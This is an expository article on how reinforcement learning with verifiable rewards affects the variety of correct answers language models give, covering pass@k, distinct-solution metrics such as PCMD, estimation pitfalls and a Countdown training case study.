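# Counting distinct valid solutions on problems with many correct answers

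## Problems with many correct answers, and why reinforcement learning might narrow them

Some problems have several correct answers, and a short program can check any of them. Graph colouring is one example. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a valid colouring gives every point a colour so that no line connects two points of the same colour. Suppose a school has exams in maths, history and biology, and three slots to hold them in: morning, afternoon and evening. Some students sit all three exams, so no two can share a slot. The exams are the points, the clashes are the lines, and the slots are the colours. Maths can take any of the three slots, history either of the two that remain, and biology the last one, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 valid timetables.

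Suppose two language models each answer this problem a hundred times. One returns the same timetable every time, with maths in the morning. The other returns all six about equally often. The checking program accepts every output, so both models are 100 per cent accurate. The difference shows up only in the number of distinct answers. Ten outputs from the first model contain one timetable, while ten from the second contain about five on average. Each timetable that passes the check is a valid solution, and the six together are the problem's solution set.

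The difference between the two models matters in practice. The school may prefer one timetable for reasons not in the prompt, but it can choose only among the timetables it receives. A search program that generates many candidates and ranks them by a further test gains nothing from duplicates. Circumstances can also change. If the maths teacher is away in the morning, four of the six timetables still work, but all hundred outputs of the first model are useless. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They took answers a model had already given, withdrew an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked the answers again. They also warn that more solutions are not better in themselves, since an answer can pass the check and still be risky or expensive.

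### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling means repeating this process from the same prompt to get many outputs, which can differ because the draws are random. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the outputs become more varied and, past some point, nonsensical.

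Pretraining first teaches a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts paired with good responses, which is a form of distillation when a stronger model wrote the responses. Many developers add preference tuning, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Below, "instruction-tuned" describes any model that has gone through SFT, with or without preference tuning.

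Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not require example answers. The model samples its own attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The number and order of training stages vary between models. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a model that went straight from SFT to RLVR on nearly 92,000 checkable prompts. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) examined the open OLMo 3 models, which went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. In "zero RL" training, RLVR starts directly from the base model.

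This literature mostly uses two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the reward an attempt earns with the reward a second network predicted, and raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected. PPO clips each update to limit how far one step can move the model from the version that produced the samples.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network: it samples a group of attempts at one problem and gives attempt *i* the score

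$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Attempts with positive scores become likelier and attempts with negative scores less likely. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that leaves out some of its normalising terms. Under the plain 0-or-1 reward, every correct attempt in a group gets the same score, whichever correct answer it contains.

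### Pass@k and the curves that cross

Accuracy on a single attempt undersells a model that solves a hard problem one time in fifty. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. The usual way to estimate it is to draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

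The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. If one of ten samples is correct, pass@1 is 0.1 and pass@5 is 0.5. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to test whether RLVR teaches a model to do anything its base model could not. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions trained directly from them with RLVR. They sampled each model up to 1,024 times per problem on six benchmarks, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. They ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics with images.

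At k = 1 the trained models score higher, often by a wide margin, but the base models improve faster as k grows and overtake them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model leads its trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. In a GRPO run that Yue and colleagues trained themselves, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9. They also listed which of the thirty problems in AIME 2024, an American school competition, each 7-billion-parameter model ever solved. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

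They concluded that RLVR makes a model produce good reasoning more often, but that the base model could already produce that reasoning, and that the trained model can no longer solve some problems the base model could. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole curve. The base model did not always overtake the RL-trained models as k grew. On MATH500, an easier set, all six RL algorithms they compared stayed slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256 (GRPO scored 97.2 per cent against 96.2), though longer GRPO training lowered its score to 95.4.

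The main reply, from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, criticized the measure. They argued that a base model with hundreds of attempts often reaches the right number through wrong reasoning, so they counted a sample only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. Because the judge can err, they ran it several times per sample. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained 32-billion-parameter model then led its base model at every k up to 1,024. The effect was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the worry and read some of the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound chain of reasoning, so lucky guesses cannot explain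 all of the base model's successes, although GSM8K is easy and the sample is tiny. The objection also has little force for problems like the exam timetable, because a timetable without clashes is correct however the model produced it.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the individual problems gained and lost. Out of about 3,400 questions, one small model with unusually long RL training gained 48 and lost 175. A sister model made real gains on a few tasks, including a graph-colouring task with twenty vertices, where it kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tested.

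Studies of newer models find similar results, with some complications. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. The trained model's 9.5-point lead over the base model at k = 1 disappeared by k = 256, where it solved 61.40 per cent of problems and the base model solved 61.64 per cent. They then had the base model write the text, replacing its first-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This hybrid solved 67.5 per cent at k = 256, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model's token choices can therefore help to solve more problems than the trained model solves by itself. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released RL models with the models they started from and found that most gains came from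 finishing within the token limit and from being right more reliably. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set, judged from only eight samples per problem.

Some researchers dispute that the limit is fixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit arises because training has nothing to reinforce when no sample for a problem is correct, and that extra structure can supply the missing signal. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account in which the boundary can both shrink and expand. The crossing has held up fairly well as a description of ordinary RLVR, but it is still an open question whether it marks a limit on what RL can do at all.

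### Solved problems and found solutions

For the exam timetable, though, none of this is quite to the point. Pass@k counts a problem as solved at the first correct sample and ignores the rest. It measures problem coverage: how many problems of a benchmark a model can solve at all. The two models at the start of this section have a pass@k of 1 for every k. They differ in solution coverage, the share of one problem's solution set that appears at least once in a given number of samples, which stays at one sixth for the first model and approaches 1 for the second. (The wording in the literature is loose here: Wu and colleagues write "solution coverage" when they count questions.)

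Pass@k does not count the distinct solutions a model finds, as one of their results illustrates. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, the RL-trained model was right 96 per cent of the time in one attempt and its starting model 12 per cent; with 2,048 attempts per problem, both models solved every problem. These figures would be the same whether the trained model's 2,048 attempts at a graph contained dozens of distinct valid colourings or only one. Competition problems such as those in AIME cannot be used to measure this variety either, since each has one number as its answer.

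The two kinds of coverage can also diverge during training. Zhou and Li followed a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. At step 275 of a PPO run, the model could still solve 64 per cent of the problems it could solve at step 50, but only 31 per cent of the individual solutions it had found at step 50 ever appeared again. Part of that loss comes from problems the model no longer solved, but solution coverage also fell by about half on problems it solved at every checkpoint.

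The hypothesis to test is that after RLVR, a model repeats one valid solution where its base model covered more. This is separate from the hypothesis of Yue and colleagues, whose result neither implies it nor rules it out. A model could become unable to solve some hard problems but keep its variety on the others, or it could solve every problem but always in the same way. It is also unclear in advance whether RLVR would increase or reduce variety. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes RLVR as freer than SFT because it reinforces any path to a correct result, while SFT holds the model to one reference path, which might suggest more variety. But a reward that treats all correct answers alike does nothing to preserve the rarer ones.

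### Three comparisons

The direct test of the hypothesis compares a pretrained base model with the model that RLVR produced from it. Yue and colleagues did this for problems in their mathematics experiments, and Zhou and Li did it for solutions in their PPO run, which started from Qwen2.5-3B. No other training stage lies between the two models, so RLVR is responsible for whatever changed. However, a base model may rarely answer in the required format. Fewer than 3 per cent of the outputs from Zhou and Li's base model were in a valid format, so they used step 50 as their reference point instead. A model with three valid outputs in a hundred cannot show more than three solutions, even if it never repeats itself. Early training that only teaches the format will then look like a gain in variety.

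An instruction-tuned starting model mostly avoids this, because it has already been trained to present answers. Yue and colleagues start from such models in their programming and image experiments, as do Zhou and Li in their second series of checkpoints, which GRPO produced from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This comparison isolates the effect of the RL stage but does not measure what the earlier stages did. If fine-tuning had already concentrated the model's output on one answer, RLVR has little left to narrow, and a flat result would not show how far the model is from the pretrained one. A fall in variety is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning may have introduced the variety that RL removed. Yang uses "base" for models that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, as do Wu and colleagues, so the word alone does not show which comparison a study makes.

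Studies of finished models have no measurement from before RL for comparison. d'Aliberti and colleagues, who also trained their own models, gave their problems to seven hosted systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and counted the different correct answers. These counts are the best evidence of what users of those systems will get, but they are weak evidence about causes. The developers release no matching checkpoint from before RL, and a large commercial model differs from a small open one in size, training data and much else. If a finished model gives the same colouring nearly every time, RLVR may have caused that, or the model may have favoured that colouring since pretraining.

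## How distinct correct solutions are counted

A study that compares two models has to count the different correct answers each one produces. The experimenter generates problems, enumerates the solutions of each, samples outputs from the models, checks them, rewrites the valid ones in a standard form, and counts the distinct ones. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when two answers are the same and in interpreting the count, since a model that is right more often tends to find more solutions even if it strongly favours one.

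### From a problem to a count

For the exam timetable, a program can try all 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of putting three exams into three slots and keep the six without a clash. Countdown has more possibilities but is still easy to enumerate. Four numbers have 24 orders, five ways of placing brackets and 64 choices of three operations, which makes 7,680 expressions to evaluate, many of them equivalent. Researchers can also start from the solutions and work back to the problem. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) used puzzles in which five items each take a different one of five values. They picked small sets of assignments and kept the sets that a list of exclusions ("E1 is not in V2") could single out exactly. They also took ordinary logic-grid puzzles, which have one solution, and removed clues until the puzzles had two, three or four solutions.

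An error in counting solutions affects every later number. Zhou and Li therefore wrote a second enumerator for Countdown that shares no code with the first, and the two produced the same full solution set for all 500 problems they tried. An audit of Hou and Tang's logic-grid prompts found that an earlier version still displayed clues they had meant to remove. With those extra clues, a puzzle may have only one correct answer, so a model that follows every clue will look repetitive. Hou and Tang fixed the prompts, regenerated all the data, and had a program read and solve each prompt exactly as the model would see it.

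The model then receives the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation and at the same settings. A checking program decides whether each output states one complete answer that meets every condition. Wrong, empty and unfinished outputs count as invalid but stay in the total. When a response ran into the length limit, Hou and Tang repeated the request once with a higher limit and kept the second response whatever it contained, because keeping the better of the two would have given long answers an extra chance. They did not choose the program that extracts the logic-grid answers until after they had collected the data, so they reran the main comparisons with a program fixed beforehand.

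Finally, a program rewrites each valid output in a canonical form, a standard notation that is the same for all outputs the equivalence rule treats as one solution. A sentence that puts history in the afternoon, maths in the morning and biology in the evening, and a table with the same content, both become "maths 1, history 2, biology 3". The number of distinct solutions is then the number of different canonical forms. If the experimenter has shuffled the labels between prompts, as Hou and Tang did in some conditions, the program first translates every answer back to the original labels. A single output can also contain several results. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, asked models for up to five test inputs at a time, each of which can expose several kinds of bug. They mapped every output to a set of results and took the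 union over all outputs.

### When two answers are the same

Take the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 with the target 24, an example from Zhou and Li. All four expressions below are correct.

| Expression | Ignoring only the order and grouping of + and × | Rewriting subtraction as signed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 | solution 1 | solution 1 |
| 5 − 9 + 4 × 7 | solution 2 | solution 1 |
| 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) | solution 3 | solution 1 |
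| 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 | solution 4 | solution 2 |

Zhou and Li ignore only the order and grouping of additions and multiplications. They count 4 × 7 − 9 + 5, 5 − 9 + 4 × 7 and 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) as three solutions because the subtractions differ. The first takes 9 from 28, the second takes 9 from 5, and the third takes the difference 9 − 5 from 28. A looser rule would treat subtraction as adding a negative number. All three expressions would then add the same terms, 4 × 7, −9 and +5, and count as one solution. The expression 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 has different terms, so it counts separately under either rule.

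A model that produced all four expressions would have found four solutions by one count and two by the other. The choice of count also changes the size of the solution set, which is the denominator of solution coverage. For their Countdown problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues use a stricter rule than Zhou and Li. They ignore the order of the two sides of an addition or multiplication but not the grouping, so (2 + 3) + 4 and 2 + (3 + 4) are different solutions. Coverage figures from the two studies are therefore not on the same scale, even though both use a puzzle called Countdown.

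No single rule for counting distinct solutions is correct in every case. If it matters only which exams share a slot, and not when each slot takes place, all six timetables are equivalent because each gives every exam its own slot. A rule that ignores slot names then counts one solution, and the model that always repeats the same timetable has found it. But that rule doesn't work for a school whose maths teacher is away in the morning, because the school needs to distinguish timetables by when the maths exam takes place.

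The number of distinct solutions can depend heavily on which solutions are treated as the same. In one task from d'Aliberti and colleagues, the model writes a short Python function that must return, for each of four given numbers, a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. Infinitely many functions do this, so two functions count as one solution if they return the same four divisors. For the inputs 18, 82, 91 and 93, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible solutions. If a divisor and its partner are also treated as the same, so that 2 and 9 are one way of splitting 18, there are only 2.

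When d'Aliberti and colleagues regraded their results with this looser rule, some of the differences between methods became much smaller. On Python problems of the second difficulty level, a training method designed to keep old solutions in use had found 0.43 more solutions per eight samples than ordinary training, but it found only 0.08 more under the looser rule. At the third level the advantage fell from 0.42 to zero, although with a differently worded prompt it remained at 0.5 or more at both levels. Most of their other comparisons held under looser rules. The meaning of a count depends on which solutions the rule treats as distinct, and grading the same outputs under both a strict and a loose rule is an easy way to check whether a result depends on that choice.

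### Counting and diversity

For one problem, let $p_c$ be the probability that a single sample is the valid solution *c*. These probabilities add up to the validity $P$, and $q_c = p_c/P$ is the share of solution *c* among the valid outputs. $M$ is the size of the solution set.

The chance that *k* independent samples all miss solution *c* is $(1-p_c)^k$. Adding up the chances of not missing each solution gives the expected number of different solutions, and dividing by the size of the set gives the expected solution coverage:

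$$\text{distinct@}k = \sum_c \left[1-(1-p_c)^k\right], \qquad \text{coverage@}k = \frac{\text{distinct@}k}{M}.$$

Zhou and Li report the observed version. For each problem, they divide the number of listed solutions that appear in 320 samples by the length of the list, then average the results over problems.

The other measures leave out the invalid outputs and describe how the valid ones divide among the solutions. Pairwise diversity, which d'Aliberti and colleagues call PCMD (pairwise correct-mode diversity), is the probability that two correct samples differ. The effective number of solutions follows directly from it:

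$$\text{PCMD} = 1-\sum_c q_c^2, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c q_c^2} = \frac{1}{1-\text{PCMD}}.$$

If all valid outputs are the same, PCMD is 0 and the effective number is 1. If they are spread evenly over *m* solutions, PCMD is 1 − 1/*m* and the effective number is *m*. Ecologists apply the same two formulas to animals grouped by species, and call PCMD the Gini–Simpson index. Hou and Tang divide the effective number by *M* to get breadth, which cannot fall below 1/*M*. A breadth of 50 per cent therefore means that all valid outputs are the same on a problem with two solutions, but that the effective number is 3 on a problem with six.

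The share of the default solution is simply

$$\max_c q_c.$$

Normalised entropy takes the whole distribution into account. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, use it to compare puzzles with different numbers of solutions:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_c q_c \ln q_c}{\ln M}.$$

It is 0 when a solver always gives the same solution and 1 when it gives all of them equally often.

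Two invented policies show how these measures can disagree. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model considered as a source of outputs. A problem has two correct solutions, *a* and *b*. Policy A gives *a* with probability 0.30 and *b* with probability 0.10, and is wrong otherwise. Policy B gives *a* with probability 0.87 and *b* with probability 0.08. A and B could be the same model before and after training.

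| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| pass@8 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| Solution coverage at 8 samples | 76% | 74% |
| Share of the default solution | 75% | 92% |
| PCMD | 0.375 | 0.154 |
| Effective number of solutions | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The two policies are nearly equal by distinct@8, but B is less than half as diverse as A by PCMD. Policy A produces 1.51 distinct solutions from about 3.2 correct samples out of eight, while B produces 1.49 from about 7.6.

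If A became as accurate as B but kept its three-to-one split between *a* and *b*, its distinct@8 would rise from 1.51 to 1.89. Moving from A to B therefore adds about 0.37 solutions through better accuracy and loses about 0.40 through the narrower split, and the raw count reflects only the small difference between them. d'Aliberti and colleagues introduced PCMD for this reason, and they define collapse as a fall in PCMD during training. They also report distinct@k minus pass@k, the expected number of solutions beyond the first (0.53 for A and 0.49 for B at eight samples), but this difference still depends on accuracy.

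Rising accuracy confounds distinct@k by increasing the count, so it can hide a loss of variety but cannot cause the count to fall. When solution coverage drops while the model gets more answers right, as in Zhou and Li's training run, the model's correct solutions have become less varied, and if anything the raw count understates the loss.

PCMD also has a weakness, which is that the number of rare solutions barely affects it, because squaring their small shares brings them close to zero. If a model gives one solution in 90 per cent of its valid outputs and a second in the other 10 per cent, its PCMD is 0.18. If that 10 per cent is instead split evenly among a hundred solutions, PCMD rises only to 0.19, although the model can now produce 101 solutions instead of two. Entropy before normalising more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.79, and a large sample would contain many more distinct solutions.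 The change is trivial for a user who takes two or three answers, but it may be the only thing that matters for a search program that draws thousands of candidates. PCMD and coverage are best read together, along with validity.

### Estimating from a limited sample

An experimenter does not know the probabilities $p_c$ and has only counts. Suppose *N* independent samples contain solution *c* exactly $n_c$ times. One could take the first *k* samples and count the different solutions, but that would waste the rest. It is better to average over every possible choice of *k* samples from the *N*:

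$$\widehat{\text{distinct@}k} = \sum_c \left[1-\binom{N-n_c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of those choices that miss solution *c*. The estimate applies the standard pass@k estimator to each solution separately and sums the results. Le Bronnec and Yokota point out that it equals pass@k if every correct output counts as the same solution. The estimate is unbiased under independent sampling, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments.

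Suppose 20 samples from policy A contain *a* six times, *b* twice and twelve wrong answers. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight of the twenty. Of these, 3,003 contain no *a* and 43,758 contain no *b*, so the estimate of distinct@8 is 0.976 + 0.653 = 1.63. The true value is 1.51. The estimate is higher even though this set has exactly the proportions expected from A, because other sets of twenty will contain *b* once or not at all (about 12 per cent have none), and their low estimates bring the average down to 1.51. Putting the observed shares into the formula for distinct@k gives the right answer for this set but is too low on average.

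Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. They use it to compare a large catch of animals with a small one, by calculating how many species the large catch would have contained if it had been as small as the other. One could equalise either the number of traps, some of which stay empty, or the number of animals. The formula above is like equalising traps, because it equalises the number of outputs, including wrong ones. Replacing *N* with the number of correct samples $n_+$, and *k* with a fixed number *m* of them, equalises the number of correct outputs instead. d'Aliberti and colleagues use this version too. With four correct samples from each, policy A yields 1.68 different solutions on average and policy B 1.30, a difference that distinct@8 concealed. With two correct samples, the expected number of different solutions is exactly 1 + PCMD.

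PCMD has its own unbiased estimate,

$$\widehat{\text{PCMD}} = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n_+(n_+-1)},$$

which compares every correct sample with every other one but never with itself. For the twenty samples from A it gives 0.43, against a true value of 0.375.

The measure requires at least two correct samples, and with exactly two it can only be 0 or 1. Eight samples from policy A contain fewer than two correct answers about 11 per cent of the time. The base model in Zhou and Li's Countdown run was correct only about once in a thousand samples, and at that rate more than 99.9 per cent of sets of eight would be unusable. The measure is undefined for these sets, not zero, so Hou and Tang leave them out of the average, as do d'Aliberti and colleagues. D'Aliberti and colleagues also draw hollow markers for averages based on fewer than 30 problems, omit averages based on fewer than five, and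 require at least 20 usable problems on each side when they compare training methods.

A model has a PCMD only on problems it solves at least twice, so a stronger model has one on harder problems as well. Unless stated otherwise, d'Aliberti and colleagues average each model's PCMD over its own usable problems, and they acknowledge that part of a difference between two models can come from the change in problems. They give every usable problem equal weight. Pooling all pairs of correct samples would let easy problems dominate the average, because eight correct answers form 28 pairs and two form only one.

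More samples per problem do not make up for having few problems. Researchers usually estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the set of problems at random and recomputing the average. Hou and Tang redraw, where they can, whole groups of puzzles that differ only in their labels. Their 24 two-solution puzzles are relabelled copies of three underlying ones, which are too few to redraw as groups. They warn that their intervals for those puzzles do not apply to other kinds of puzzles.

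### What a perfectly even model would score

Incomplete coverage does not prove that a model has a favourite. If a model chose among the six timetables with equal probability, eight samples would cover

$$1-(5/6)^8 \approx 77\%$$

of them on average, or 4.6 of the six. It would take nearly 15 samples on average to see all six. A coverage of 70 per cent at eight samples is therefore close to the best one can hope for from independent sampling, while the same figure at 320 samples would mean that some timetables are very rare or absent.

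Chance also makes one solution look like a default. If a fair coin is tossed 32 times, the more frequent side gets about 57 per cent of the tosses on average. Hou and Tang use this as their baseline for puzzles with two solutions and 32 valid outputs. With six solutions, the most frequent one gets about 26 per cent, although each has a true probability of only 17 per cent. The distortion is larger in smaller samples. With eight coin tosses, the more frequent side gets 64 per cent on average. A default share therefore means little unless one subtracts the share that uniform sampling would produce with the same number of valid outputs.

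Hou and Tang compute the effective number from observed shares, which gives it the opposite bias. With 32 valid outputs and six solutions, even a perfectly uniform model would score a breadth of about 87 per cent rather than 100. Hou and Tang account for this by forecasting the breadth expected from 32 draws, so their forecasts and observations have the same bias.

### Sample budget, temperature and truncation

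The number of samples can determine which model looks more varied. With four samples, policy B finds more solutions than A (1.28 against 1.10). At seven they are level, and at sixteen A leads by 1.81 to 1.74. At 64 both have found nearly all the solutions, and the difference is gone. A researcher who stopped at four samples would report that training broadened the answers. Such reversals also occur with real models. Le Bronnec and Yokota compared 24 combinations of model and settings on five tasks. On four of the tasks, the combination with the highest coverage after one attempt was no longer ahead at the full budget of five to twenty attempts. A curve over many values of *k* is therefore far more informative than the result at a single value.

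The formulas assume independent samples. In chained generation, each prompt includes the model's earlier answers and asks for something new, so each answer depends on the ones before it. A subset such as the first, fourth and seventh answers is therefore not a run that the model could have produced. For this setting, Le Bronnec and Yokota ran three separate chains per problem and counted solutions from the start of each.

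Temperature changes the distribution being sampled. Suppose that the choice between *a* and *b* in policy B depends on a single token, with probabilities of 92 and 8 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the rarer token rises to 23 per cent, and at 0.7 it falls to about 3. Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p* and discards the rest. At a top-p of 0.9, the token for *a* exceeds the limit by itself, so solution *b* can never appear. Policy A, with a split of 75 to 25, would keep both, so this setting makes B look completely collapsed but leaves A unchanged.

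Zhou and Li tested twenty combinations of sampling settings on the last checkpoint of their PPO run. At temperature 0.7, raising top-p from 0.9 to 1.0 increased solution coverage from 10.8 to 13.8 per cent and hardly changed accuracy. The highest coverage, 19.4 per cent, came at temperature 2.0 with a filter called min-p, which drops tokens far less likely than the most likely one. Accuracy at that setting was 23.8 per cent, down from 28.4. Without the filter, accuracy at the same temperature fell to 0.9 per cent. No setting came near the 33.7 per cent the model covered at step 50, so cautious sampling alone does not explain the narrowing.

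The effect of temperature varies between models. Le Bronnec and Yokota found that raising it from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in 25 of those 38 the quality of a single output fell. Temperature had little effect on the small Qwen model that d'Aliberti and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, whose PCMD on graph colouring never exceeded 0.021 at six temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0. Two models should at least be compared at the same settings, and preferably at several temperatures, because one may have a sharper output distribution than the other at the same nominal temperature. This is difficult with published models because they often come with different recommended settings. Hou and Tang followed the developers' advice and sampled Qwen3-1.7B at temperature 0.6 and the gpt-oss models at 1.0. This reflects ordinary use, but it doesn't separate the effect of the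 model from the effect of its settings.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Comparing a fixed number of correct samples, as above, removes the accuracy confound but drops problems with too few correct samples. Comparing settings or checkpoints that are right about equally often also removes it and keeps all the problems, but may require an unusual temperature for one of the models. Neither method guarantees that the two models are correct on the same problems, so the comparison should also be limited to problems that both can solve.

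Hou and Tang took a third approach in their experiments with altered prompts. They decided in advance that validity could change by at most three percentage points on their symbolic puzzles and five on the logic grids. An alteration passes the test if breadth rises and the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change in validity lies within the limit. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a small, noisy experiment could easily produce one. The limit applies to improvements as well as declines, and one model failed because its validity rose by 3.7 points, with an interval that reached 4.9. This is sensible if the aim is to isolate diversity, though users would be unlikely to object to the improvement.

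### Solutions that never appeared

For molecules or code repairs, nobody can list every valid solution, so there is no $M$, and solution coverage and normalised entropy are undefined. Distinct@k, PCMD and the effective number still work because they need only the solutions that were found. For some of their tasks, d'Aliberti and colleagues have a list of certified solutions that may be incomplete, so coverage of that list may differ from coverage of all valid solutions.

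When there is no complete list of valid solutions, statistics can partly make up for it by estimating how many have not yet been found. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of solutions that appeared exactly once, $f_1$. After *N* samples, the probability that the next one is a valid solution not seen before is roughly $f_1/N$. If 30 molecules appeared exactly once in 200 samples, about 15 per cent of further samples should be new valid molecules. The ecologist Anne Chao later derived an estimate for the number of solutions still missing, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of solutions seen exactly twice. If 15 molecules appeared twice in the same example, at least about 30 more remain unseen.

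These estimates cover only the solutions that this model would eventually produce at these settings, not all the valid solutions that exist. If a model returns one molecule 200 times, no solution has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new one is zero, even if thousands of other molecules would pass the check. The estimates are also unreliable in small samples. Twenty samples from policy B miss solution *b* about 19 per cent of the time. When that happens, usually no solution has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new solution is zero although the true chance is 8 per cent.

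If a known solution never appears in *n* samples, its probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Zhou and Li checked this on the late Countdown model by drawing 1,024 samples per problem and splitting them in half. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, and found 337 groups that were absent from the first 512 samples, all but one of which were also absent from the second 512. The upper bound for each absent group is about 0.6 per cent, so a model that gives a solution once in a thousand attempts can still find it with enough samples.

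## Countdown: an arithmetic puzzle followed through training

In Countdown, the player must use each of three or four given numbers exactly once, adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so a researcher can save copies of a model during training and check how many solutions each copy still finds. Zhou and Li did this for two training runs. They also tried to determine whether a model that stopped returning a solution no longer started on it, or started on it and then made a mistake.

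### Two training runs

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, with PPO for 276 steps and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. During training, the model made one attempt per problem rather than a group of attempts. They didn't use a KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages a model from drifting away from a reference version. They then drew 320 samples from each checkpoint on each of 150 new problems, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and cut off responses at 256 tokens.

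The other run is public and comes from *Mini-R1*, a tutorial in which Schmid (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 450 steps and released the checkpoints. The model made eight attempts per problem, and each could earn one reward for the right format and another for a correct equation. Schmid kept a weak KL penalty after a stronger one, combined with a higher learning rate, had made training unstable. His prompt asks for one equation and does not mention variety. Zhou and Li used 135 of their 150 test problems, dropping the 15 that were among the 50,000 Schmid had set aside for his experiment. They kept their sampling settings but allowed 1,024 tokens per response. Their starting point is step 25, the earliest checkpoint with more than 90 per cent of outputs in the required format.

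### Accuracy rises and coverage falls

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage at 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 54.3% | 28.3% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
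| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The base model covers 9.7 per cent of the solution set and the final PPO model 11.1 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence against the idea that the base model covered more, because fewer than 3 per cent of its outputs are well formed and its 320 samples contain on average less than one correct answer per problem. The final model's 320 samples contain about 91 correct answers per problem, yet cover hardly more of the solution set. A fair count for the base model would need many more samples, or a prompt that gets it to answer in the right format. The PPO run does establish that coverage falls from an early checkpoint, after the model has learned to present an answer.

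Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rises from 5.1 to 28.5 per cent, a little under sixfold. (Zhou and Li report a rise of more than fiftyfold, which would fit a start at step 25 but not at step 50.) Solution coverage falls by two thirds over the same period, and the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap (27.7 to 39.7 per cent at step 50, and 7.9 to 14.5 at step 275). Accuracy is highest at step 150, so the last part of the run loses solutions without becoming more accurate. More than half of the coverage had already gone by step 150, which suggests that the narrowing is not just a symptom of a run going bad.

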